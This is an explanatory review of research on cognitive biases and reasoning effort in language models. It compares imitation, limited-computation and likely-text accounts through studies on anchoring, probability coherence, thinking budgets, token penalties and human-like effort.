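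A model's architecture can also produce biases. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes some effects of word order to the transformer's design, which lets each position use only the positions before it, regardless of the training data.

Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. After its original tuning, T5 scored 0.17 for the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure things, and OLMo scored −0.13. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. Both models had been trained on a huge amount of human text, so simple imitation should have biased them in the same direction.

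Language models can copy a bias described in their prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, and told them that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then favoured payments in Tenits, though less strongly when this reduced their expected winnings. They favoured Tenits even when the stated preferences gave no information about the currencies, as when people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas.

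In another experiment, the models were given scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, even though the papers described it as a bias. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which is close to an instruction to follow the paper. A model's response to text in a prompt is also weak evidence about what it learned from text in training.

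### Training on arithmetic alone

A stronger test leaves all human judgments out of the training data. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small transformer, with about 10 million weights, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The training data contained no sentences. Arithmetic like this is needed to calculate a gamble's expected payoff and the present value of a delayed payment, which is discounted for each period of waiting.

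The researchers gave the network the equations for options that people had faced in earlier experiments, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a regression that used this activity to predict how often people chose each option. The network itself didn't make any choices. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained, in two sets of risky choices and two sets of choices between earlier and later payments.

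| Method | Risky (choices13k) | Risky (cpc18) | Delayed (gershman20) | Delayed (agrawal23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on realistic numbers | 70.8% | 65.5% | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Network trained on evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Realistic numbers, no correct answers | 61.4% | 33.8% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Untrained network | 21.0% | 28.4% | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, given the same equations | 63.6% | 34.8% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
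| Standard psychological model | 51.5% | 54.2% | 53.4% | 36.1% |

The standard model for risky choice is prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. Zhu and colleagues found similar distortions inside the network trained on realistic numbers. Its best-fitting probability curve had a parameter of 0.58, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 in a classic study of people. It weighted losses about 1.4 times as much as gains, compared with about 2.25 times in people. Networks trained on evenly spread numbers had less human-like curves.

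The regression probably accounts for part of the high percentages. It was fitted to human choices and had 960 internal numbers available for each problem, while prospect theory has only a few adjustable parameters. Even the network trained without any correct answers did better than the standard model on three of the four data sets. But the regression can't account for all of the success, because it did badly with an untrained network.

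The curves are better evidence against imitation, since they seem to come from the frequency of different numbers. But those frequencies partly reflect human language. The realistic probabilities followed the phrases English speakers use to describe chances, while the realistic amounts followed payments from British bank accounts. The network therefore learned which numbers people often use, even though it learned no human judgments about gambles. It also learned by predicting the next token, so the experiment can't separate the effects of limited computation from a tendency to predict likely text.

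Some human-like patterns appear without training on human text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained networks from scratch on memory tasks. GPT-2 networks that had to learn both to recall whole lists and to track recent items remembered the beginning and end of a list best, as people do. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found the same pattern in a language model that isn't a transformer. A shared task may therefore be enough to produce this likeness, without shared hardware or human text.

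### Probabilities that don't add up

Another human-like error appears when one asks for several related probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three less capable models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. Coherent answers should make this quantity zero:

$$Z = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

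People's answers typically make it positive, and the models' answers deviated in much the same way, though less in the larger models. One theory of the human error, the Bayesian Sampler, treats it as a sensible response to limited computation. The mind imagines $N$ cases and counts how often the event happens. Because a small sample is unreliable, it then pulls the result towards the middle:

$$\text{average estimate} = \frac{Np + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

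Here $p$ is the underlying probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the prior expectation. If the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, then 10 samples with $\beta = 1$ give average estimates of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50, so $Z$ is about 0.08. With 100 samples, $Z$ falls to about 0.01.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that next-word prediction leads models to do something similar, because it involves implicit Bayesian inference. That would combine two of the explanations, since the prior matters most when computation is limited. But they didn't observe any sampling inside the models, and a model that always answered 0.5 would also make $Z$ positive. Repeated answers varied most when they averaged around 0.5, as people's do, but answers close to 0 or 1 have less room to vary.

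Current models' errors look less human. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models evidence about a hidden fact, such as whether a source was careful. The models estimated the probability of a claim directly and also gave separate estimates from which that probability could be calculated. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two results differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted after rewording.

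These inconsistencies mostly varied from one problem to another, with no direction common to all the models. On claims made of several parts, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole too high a probability compared with the parts, as people do in the conjunction fallacy. Gemini tended to give it too low a probability. If the models had all copied the same human habit, their errors should have gone in the same direction. The amount of reasoning also didn't predict coherence, although comparing different models is a poor substitute for varying how much a single model can reason.

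### An experiment to separate the explanations

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text, but judged it too expensive. Using small models and artificial text should make this affordable. Researchers could write a program that generates stories in which characters make estimates and choices, then train models that differ in only one respect at a time. The test problems would have to be new so that no model could have memorised the answers.

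| Change | If imitation causes the bias | If limited computation does | If likely text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters judge correctly instead of with a human bias | Bias disappears | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| The wrong answer's words become rarer in unrelated passages | Little change | Little change | Bias shrinks |
| The model gets more layers or reasoning tokens | Little change | Bias shrinks | Little change |

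When the characters' judgments change, the program would need to adjust other passages so that each answer stays as common overall as it was before. Otherwise, the change would also test the effect of how common each answer is in the text.

Researchers should also test the changes in combination, because the causes may interact. For the model that couldn't tell 29 letters from 30, favoring the more common number was reasonable only because its count was unreliable. If extra layers made the count exact, the frequency of "30" should stop affecting the answer. If the model still answered 30 for a string of 29 letters, limited computation would not fully explain its bias toward likely text.

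## Experiments that change how much a model can think

If a bias comes from saving computation, it should shrink when each step of thinking takes fewer resources and grow when another task competes for those resources. For example, the resource-rational model of human anchoring predicts that people will stop adjusting their estimates sooner when taking longer carries a larger penalty. Language models allow a more direct test because an experimenter can switch reasoning on and off in some of them without changing the weights, and then count the reasoning tokens.

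### Six biases and four thinking budgets

Obada Kraishan ran a test of this kind in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, using 30 short decision scenarios, or vignettes, five for each of six biases. Every vignette had two versions that differed only in something that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a number mentioned beforehand. The models answered by picking a point on a scale of 7 or 11 options, and Kraishan scored the shift between the two versions:

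$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average options chosen with and without the manipulation, and $n$ is the number of options. The sign of $k$, which is 1 or −1, is chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people tend to go. If a high anchor moves the average choice from 5 to 6.5 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.15.

The seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning sibling, or with the same model with reasoning turned off, and requested thinking budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Collecting ten answers for every combination took 12,350 calls.

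Reasoning models turned out to be no less biased. Ignoring direction, their scores were on average 0.031 larger than those of their siblings, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). Nor did any model's bias reliably fall as it used more reasoning tokens. The direction of the biases was more surprising:

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
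| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes) | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Escalation, confirmation bias, framing and loss aversion all leaned the opposite way in all seven models. But with just five vignettes per bias, Kraishan could establish only the framing reversal after correcting for the number of tests.

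The reversals make the overall result harder to interpret, because a score that ignores direction counts every shift as an error. Kraishan points out that someone maximising expected value would produce the loss-aversion result. If the models were doing that, the largest shift in the study was not an error, and there was no reason to expect more thinking to shrink it. Kraishan also checked each bias separately and found no reliable decline in any, but a moderate decline could easily go undetected with only five vignettes.

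Anchoring is therefore the best test of the resource-rational account here. Scores ranged from 0.11 for Qwen3's reasoning version to 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. The account predicts this order, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### What the models actually spent

A thinking budget is a request, and most of these models didn't treat it as a limit. Kraishan logged the average number of reasoning tokens per call:

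| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising the budget eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, increased Claude's token use by 42 per cent and no other model's by more than 9 per cent. The requested budgets therefore greatly overstated the increase in thinking. The service that relayed the requests in effect converted all three of GPT-5.1's budgets to the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a budget of zero, so Kraishan excluded those answers. At 1,024 tokens, the two models exceeded the budget in 79 and 52 per cent of calls respectively.

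Comparing Claude and GPT-5.1 each with and without reasoning is informative because each model's weights stay the same. From no reasoning to about 600 tokens, Claude's bias rose by about 0.03 in the fitted trend, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's bias rose by about 0.06, a change that was reliable by only one of two statistical tests.

This is a problem for the idea that models are biased because they stop thinking too soon. Claude stopped with thousands of tokens left, so the budget didn't limit it. Training may have taught it to stop when more reasoning usually stops helping, but then the first few hundred tokens should have removed at least some of the bias, and there is no sign that they did.

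Kraishan tried a simpler change, telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but by an average of only 0.015, less than a tenth of the original effect, and the fall narrowly missed significance (p = .057). All the models tested are well behind today's best, which may reason differently about such decisions.

### Studies that found less anchoring

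Other researchers have found that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a stated figure, and then estimated it. The strength of anchoring was

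$$A = \left| \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}} \right|$$

A score of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the score was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. They used a similar test for the other 40 questions, which followed an irrelevant remark, such as a mention of the number on which a slot machine had stopped.

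The two reasoning models had the lowest totals, with DeepSeek-R1 anchored on 25 of the 100 questions and Qwen3 on 22. But GPT-4o, which doesn't generate reasoning tokens, was anchored on 27 of 99, and it did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on the irrelevant numbers. The gap between GPT-4o and the smallest models was much wider, with Qwen2.5-0.5B anchored on about 60 per cent of questions. These differences may not reflect the amount of thinking, because larger models can recall more facts, and a model that can recall the answer doesn't have to estimate it from an anchor.

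Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce anchoring in two small models. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each was anchored.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Extra turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Setting out a standard, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Both models anchored more often when given an extra turn, even though it gave them more computation. When they first had to set out a standard for their answer, Llama anchored much less. Qwen anchored less on the higher-or-lower questions but more on the irrelevant numbers, so its overall rate did not fall. How the models used the extra tokens evidently mattered more than having them.

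Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, studied anchoring in price negotiations between two models. In some rounds they told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in some of those they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Each buyer negotiated 322 times per condition over goods from real online listings. The table converts the average results into dollars for one listing, an apartment with a target price of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer.

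| Buyer | Extra paid after a high opening | Extra paid when warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $270 | $230 |
| o1 (reasoning) | $290 | $140 |
| Qwen2.5 | $290 | $140 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | $190 | $0 |

The comparison between QwQ and Qwen2.5 is the closest in the study, because QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5, and it favours the resource-rational account. The evidence from o1 is mixed, because o1 resisted the high opening better than GPT-4o only after a warning. An opening price is also an unusual anchor because it contains information about what the seller might accept, so a buyer who responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Reasoning models may just bargain harder in general, since QwQ got better prices than Qwen2.5 even when the seller wasn't instructed to start high.

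### Why the results differ

The studies measured quite different things. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 versions of a single anchoring test, which differ in the model, the instructions, the question, the distance of the anchor, how the model encounters the anchor, and the treatment of extreme answers. The purpose was to show that such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions.

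Another possible reason is that extra thinking can correct an estimate only if it brings in useful information. A model that doesn't remember the number of Norwegian fjords can still reason from the length of the coast. But a vignette about a manager's decision may leave nothing more to work out, so another thousand tokens would go over the same few facts. The model of human anchoring has the same limit when people know little about a quantity.

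This reply reconciles the cost account with Kraishan's result but makes the account harder to refute. Using it requires an independent measure of what the model knows, which looks feasible. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were swayed by them when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. A researcher could measure confidence before showing any anchor, then vary how much the model reasons. The cost account predicts that reasoning will reduce anchoring most on questions where the model is unsure at first but becomes more accurate when it reasons without an anchor.

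Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite evidence that a model which begins with a poor approach loses almost 20 per cent in performance, because later checking rarely corrects that approach. If an anchor influences the opening lines of the reasoning, the rest may build on it, and more tokens would then extend the error instead of correcting it.

### Asking for several estimates

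People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang (November 2026) tested whether something similar works for language models by asking for either a single estimate or five estimates with weights. The prompts included anchors, set at one and a half times the true value and two thirds of it, and described them as the output of an unrelated random-number generator.

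The effect went in opposite directions in the two models with the clearest changes. Qwen3-8B's anchoring score fell from 0.95 to 0.34 when it gave five estimates, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These results are descriptive, and Jhang didn't count either as a confirmed effect.

Five numbers in one answer aren't five independent samples, because each number can depend on the ones before it. Qwen3-8B practically repeated the anchor when it gave a single number, so a list at least allowed other values to appear. A model that was already unaffected by the anchor had little to gain from a list and could include values that it would otherwise have left out. This explanation is a guess, since the study didn't look inside the models. Either way, the cost account doesn't predict that the same extra output would help one model and harm another.

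Newer models are difficult to test this way because they can already answer too many of the questions. In preliminary checks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many correctly that Jhang dropped the anchoring tests planned for them and only described the results. The random numbers hardly affected GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Reading while doing sums

The opposite approach is to leave a model less capacity for the task. In people, this strengthens some biases but not others. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that a complicated conversation beforehand made people more susceptible to framing effects but no more inclined to stick with the status quo.

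Load also affects how people read. A busy reader is more likely to settle for a "good-enough" reading that goes by plausibility instead of grammar. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, looked for the same habit in seven language models. They used implausible sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" along with plausible ones, added two unrelated clauses to each, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail. There were three conditions:

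- **Single task.** The model read the sentence and answered the question.
- **Noisy.** Parts of sums appeared between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and the model had to ignore them.
- **Dual task.** The text contained the same sums, but the model had to solve them and then answer the question.

If load makes a reader rely on plausibility, accuracy should fall more for implausible sentences than for plausible ones. The researchers therefore compared the accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence across conditions. They also ran the test on people. Among the 14 with usable data, the gap was 2.5 percentage points in the single task, 3.5 in the noisy condition and 6.4 in the dual task, but the group was too small for a statistical test.

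GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. On four of the six kinds of sentence, it understood implausible sentences less well in the dual task than in the other two conditions. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini also understood them less well in the dual task, but their accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent throughout. Errors were most common when the sums had 30 digits, and were concentrated in sentences that become plausible without their small grammatical words, such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", which reduces to "bartender blend cocktail".

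The noisy and dual conditions contained identical sums, so Emura and Sugawara argue that the extra errors must come from having to solve them rather than from longer, messier input, which could cause such errors without any competition for resources. They also cite earlier work in which longer sentences reduced accuracy without increasing reliance on plausibility. A habit of answering yes doesn't fully explain the errors either, because GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed the wider gap whether the right answer was yes or no.

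That reply works for three of the seven models. The other four, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, did worse when sums they could ignore were present, and having to solve the sums generally didn't reduce their performance further, which looks like distraction. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats irrelevant material and a second task as separate kinds of load. Even for GPT-4o, the dual task added more than arithmetic, because the instructions were more complicated and the model had to give other answers first.

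It is also unclear which resource the sums use up. A person who does arithmetic has less time and attention for reading. A language model runs all its layers at every position with or without sums, so the sums don't take serial steps away from reading. The two tasks could still compete for attention between positions, or for space in the vectors that hold intermediate results. The high scores of o3-mini and o4-mini fit the idea that reasoning tokens relieve this competition, because a model could use them to write out the sentence without the sums. But these models might also be better readers, and Emura and Sugawara didn't vary how much the models reasoned.

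### Charging for every token

Most developers who reward right answers give a model no reason to think briefly. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, added a reason by charging for each reasoning token during training:

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma \, l(z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the correct answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability $\pi$ that the model gives to the correct answer. The last term is the number of tokens, $l(z)$, multiplied by a penalty per token, $\gamma$. The whole expression is close to the resource-rational formula.

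In an invented example, a model's score for reasoning is the increase in the natural log of the probability it gives the right answer, minus a penalty of 0.01 per token. If that probability is 0.2 without reasoning, a 50-token explanation that raises it to 0.8 scores 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89. A 150-token explanation that raises it to 0.9 scores about zero, because the gain and the penalty are both about 1.50. If the model starts at 0.9, even perfect reasoning can gain only 0.105, so any explanation longer than ten tokens would lower the score.

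The researchers trained two small Llama models on science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions. For each question, a model wrote four pieces of reasoning, and they trained it further on those with above-average reward. They compared this with STaR, an established method that keeps any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, whatever its length.

The token penalty cut token use by 23 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 32 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model. Both models evidently hadn't needed many of those tokens, since accuracy rose slightly, from 47.4 to 50.1 per cent in the smaller model and from 61.9 to 63.5 per cent in the larger, although the margins of error overlap.

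A penalty on each token should make answers shorter, so the more interesting question is which answers the models shortened most. The fifth prediction is that a model should cut reasoning most where it helps least. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning, and hard otherwise.

| Model and training | Tokens, hard questions | Tokens, easy questions |
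|---|---|---|
| 3B, no price (STaR) | 195 | 128 |
| 3B, price per token | 145 | 72 |
| 8B, no price (STaR) | 202 | 129.5 |
| 8B, price per token | 139 | 89 |

The smaller model behaved as predicted, cutting 44 per cent of its tokens on easy questions and 26 per cent on hard ones. The larger model cut 31 per cent on both. The token penalty made it write less, but didn't make it any better at limiting its reasoning to questions where reasoning was worthwhile.

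Llama's own instruction-tuned versions, which had no such penalty, fit the other half of the prediction. They wrote nearly the same amount on easy questions as on hard ones, 221 tokens against 222 in the smaller model and 226 against 228 in the larger. But STaR had no penalty either, and its models still wrote about a third less on easy questions, so a model can adjust its effort without one. STaR's models may have learned this from their training examples, since a common-sense question usually needs a shorter explanation than a mathematical one.

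Later work has applied similar pressure to models that already reason at length. De Sabbata and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, who added a length penalty to the reward for correct answers and shortened reasoning in mathematics. OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens is a commercial example from 2026. None of this work tests whether penalizing reasoning makes a model more biased, as the cost account predicts. Training two copies of a model with different penalties and giving both the same anchoring questions would separate the effect of the penalty from other differences between models.

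A penalty on thinking can also affect how a model handles unfamiliar questions. De Sabbata and colleagues tested their models on a broad set of multiple-choice questions not used in training. The smaller model used 36 per cent fewer tokens than with STaR, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 29.5 per cent compared with 27.0. Its cuts were smaller in subjects such as physics and engineering, which need several steps, than in subjects that mainly test memory. The larger model used 28 per cent fewer tokens, but its accuracy was lower, at 36.4 per cent compared with 40.2. The margins of error just overlap, so the drop may be chance. If it is real, the model had learned to think only as much as its training questions required, and so thought too little on harder ones.

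## Whether reasoning models spend effort where people do

Reasoning models tend to write more reasoning for the problems that take people longest, even when nobody penalizes long reasoning. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) found this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by comparing people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. They counted tokens instead of measuring time because how long a model takes depends more on the computer it runs on than on how much it reasons, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

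The seven tasks ranged from simple arithmetic to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that within a task, the correlation between token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57. Token counts therefore accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times in a typical task (0.57 squared is about 0.32). The correlation between average token counts and average response times across the seven tasks was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points, and a high correlation is easier to get when tasks differ so much in difficulty.

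DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded it for correct answers, not for taking as long as people do. Resource-rational analysis suggests that people and models should both think longer where thinking helps more. If they do, they should spend more effort on the same problems, but such a match could also have other causes.

### Similar effort, different procedures

Two procedures can take longer on the same problems and have nothing else in common. For example, two people might look up names in alphabetical lists. One reads from the top. The other starts in the middle, works out which half contains the name, and keeps halving. The table shows the average number of names the first person has to look at and the most the second could need.

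| Names in the list | Reading from the top | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 14 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.99 on logarithmic scales, higher than any in the study, even though the two people search in different ways.

Marin Dujmović objected to de Varda's study on these grounds in 2026, using an analogy between a bird and a car. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in effort, not in mechanism, and that this similarity still needed explaining.

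The problems themselves could explain much of the match between people's response times and models' token counts. Any solver that works step by step will take longer over a problem that needs more steps. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning length at which language models were most likely to be right rose with the number of steps in the underlying process, but not with the number of states the process could be in. If people also slow down mainly because of the number of steps, their times would match the models' token counts even if memory and parallel computation required entirely different amounts of resources in brains than in models.

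### Whether the extra tokens do anything

A correlation between tokens and response times also doesn't show that the model needs the tokens. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues varied how much the open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned, from no reasoning at all to high effort. Its accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks they took from the original study. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer with two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and reproduce that pattern whether or not the length helps.

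De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the reasoning is linked to accuracy and does follow the main dimensions of difficulty. Hu and Wang's results support the second claim. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carry versus a carry, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. Across sums written in numerals and in words, two models and three effort settings, the harder sums got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The three settings produced nearly identical reasoning, so this is closer to 16 separate comparisons than to 48, but the result is still consistent. Carrying reliably slowed people down only when the sums were in numerals, and the larger model showed the same difference, which a fixed habit of writing at length wouldn't produce.

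This answers only half of the objection. If a model is just as accurate without its reasoning, the extra tokens it writes on harder problems gain it nothing, and the way it distributes them can't be resource-rational, however closely that resembles the way people distribute effort. A defender can reply that the tasks were too easy for the tokens to matter. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 97.2 per cent on six of them, which left little room for improvement. Arthur (2026) later studied harder material in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* and found that higher effort settings raised accuracy on the hardest third of the problems.

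In a letter, Yueqing Hu (of Hu and Wang) raised the related objection that reasoning tokens may help the model produce its later text without describing the computation that leads to the answer. There is good evidence for this. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, researchers trained simple classifiers to read a model's final answer from its internal activity. They found that models often continue reasoning after the classifiers can read the answer, and that stopping at that point could save up to 68 per cent of the tokens with very little loss of accuracy.

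De Varda and colleagues replied that a model's reasoning doesn't have to describe its thinking accurately to be a good measure of effort, since people's accounts of their own thinking aren't always accurate either. They had already noticed that a model's reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when its answer is right. Their reply works if the aim is only to predict how long people will take, but it is less convincing if the token count is supposed to measure the effort needed to solve the problem, because tokens written after the answer is settled aren't part of that effort. Goodfire also found that the amount of surplus reasoning varies with task difficulty, so it could change the correlation and not just add noise to it.

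### Changing the effort and copying the reasoning

Hu and Wang tested whether the match would change if a model thought more or less. They gave six of the original tasks to two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort. The average match within tasks was 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562, on a scale where a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.55. Across tasks, the correlation was about 0.89 at every setting. The statistical tests slightly favoured no difference between settings but were inconclusive.

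The effort settings hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the high setting produced almost the same number of tokens as the low one, and on other tasks the differences were modest. Hu and Wang had said beforehand that an unchanged match would be uninformative if this happened. They nevertheless conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting is only a ceiling. The claim about the ceiling is plausible, and it fits the bias experiments, where some models left most of their thinking budgets unused. But testing whether the match survives a real change in effort would require an experiment in which the models' effort does change.

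Changing the training has a much clearer effect. Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the reasoning that a larger one has written. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with six small models that had learned from its reasoning, and with instruction-tuned versions of the same small models that hadn't. (The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about someone who copies another city's way of walking and forgets how to walk.)

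| Model | Average match with people, within tasks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six small models before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six small models after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

Distillation made the small models more accurate, but their effort resembled people's less than before. This counts against Vankov and colleagues' suggestion that models match people because they have copied longer solutions to harder problems. The small models had copied the reasoning of a model that matched people well, and their own match got worse. (The reasoning they copied may have been about quite different problems, though.)

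Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a distilled small model learns to write a lot without learning when that is worthwhile. Reinforcement learning preserves long reasoning only if it tends to end in a correct answer, whereas distillation trains the small model to reproduce every token, useful or not. This seems reasonable, but their main evidence doesn't support it. They found that tokens per correct answer rose by a factor of about 2.44, and concluded that the small models lengthen their reasoning by the same factor regardless of difficulty. Multiplying every length by 2.44 only adds a constant to its logarithm, and they used log lengths to measure the match with people, so the correlation would not have changed. It fell, so the small models must also have changed which problems they wrote most about.

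The table also casts doubt on the claim that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. DeepSeek-V3 and the undistilled small models are not specialised reasoning models, yet they showed most of R1's match to human effort when prompted to think step by step. A good part of the match may come from ordinary training on text, in which people explain harder things at greater length, or from the problems themselves.

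### Problems with no visible signs of difficulty

In formal logic, a model could learn which kinds of argument are usually hard and write more for those. Arthur therefore turned to abductive reasoning, which is finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, as when someone sees wet grass and concludes that it rained. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end of the story "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is that the phone rang, and the form of the question doesn't show how hard it is.

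Arthur gave 160 such items to 120 people, each of whom answered 40. People took longer to respond to longer items (r = 0.67), so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. The remaining correlations for seven reasoning models, five of them from de Varda's study, ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, had the lowest correlation, at 0.20, but R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher, so the evidence that reasoning training makes the difference is again weak.

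Single runs probably understate the match. When Arthur added randomness to GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning and averaged 25 runs, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging over several people similarly gives a steadier estimate of how long a problem takes. Hu and Wang used one run per problem, with no randomness.

People also tended to get the same items wrong as the models. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on items that R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8 per cent of the time on the others. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning and had not simply memorised the answers. Some of the overlap may instead come from items whose official answer is debatable. Each item had two options, so a score below 50 per cent suggests that many people preferred the explanation marked wrong, and on some items they may have had good reason to.

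Errors can be better evidence of a procedure than timing is. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. For each one, a language model edited a program that solves the puzzle until it produced that wrong answer. This worked for about half of the human errors considered. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, the edited programs were 19.1 per cent shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2 per cent when the same method had to reproduce correct answers, so people seem to have used simpler rules than the puzzles required. About a fifth of the errors came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. One person picked the rightmost object when the rule was to pick the least common one, which gave the right result in the first two examples but not in the third.

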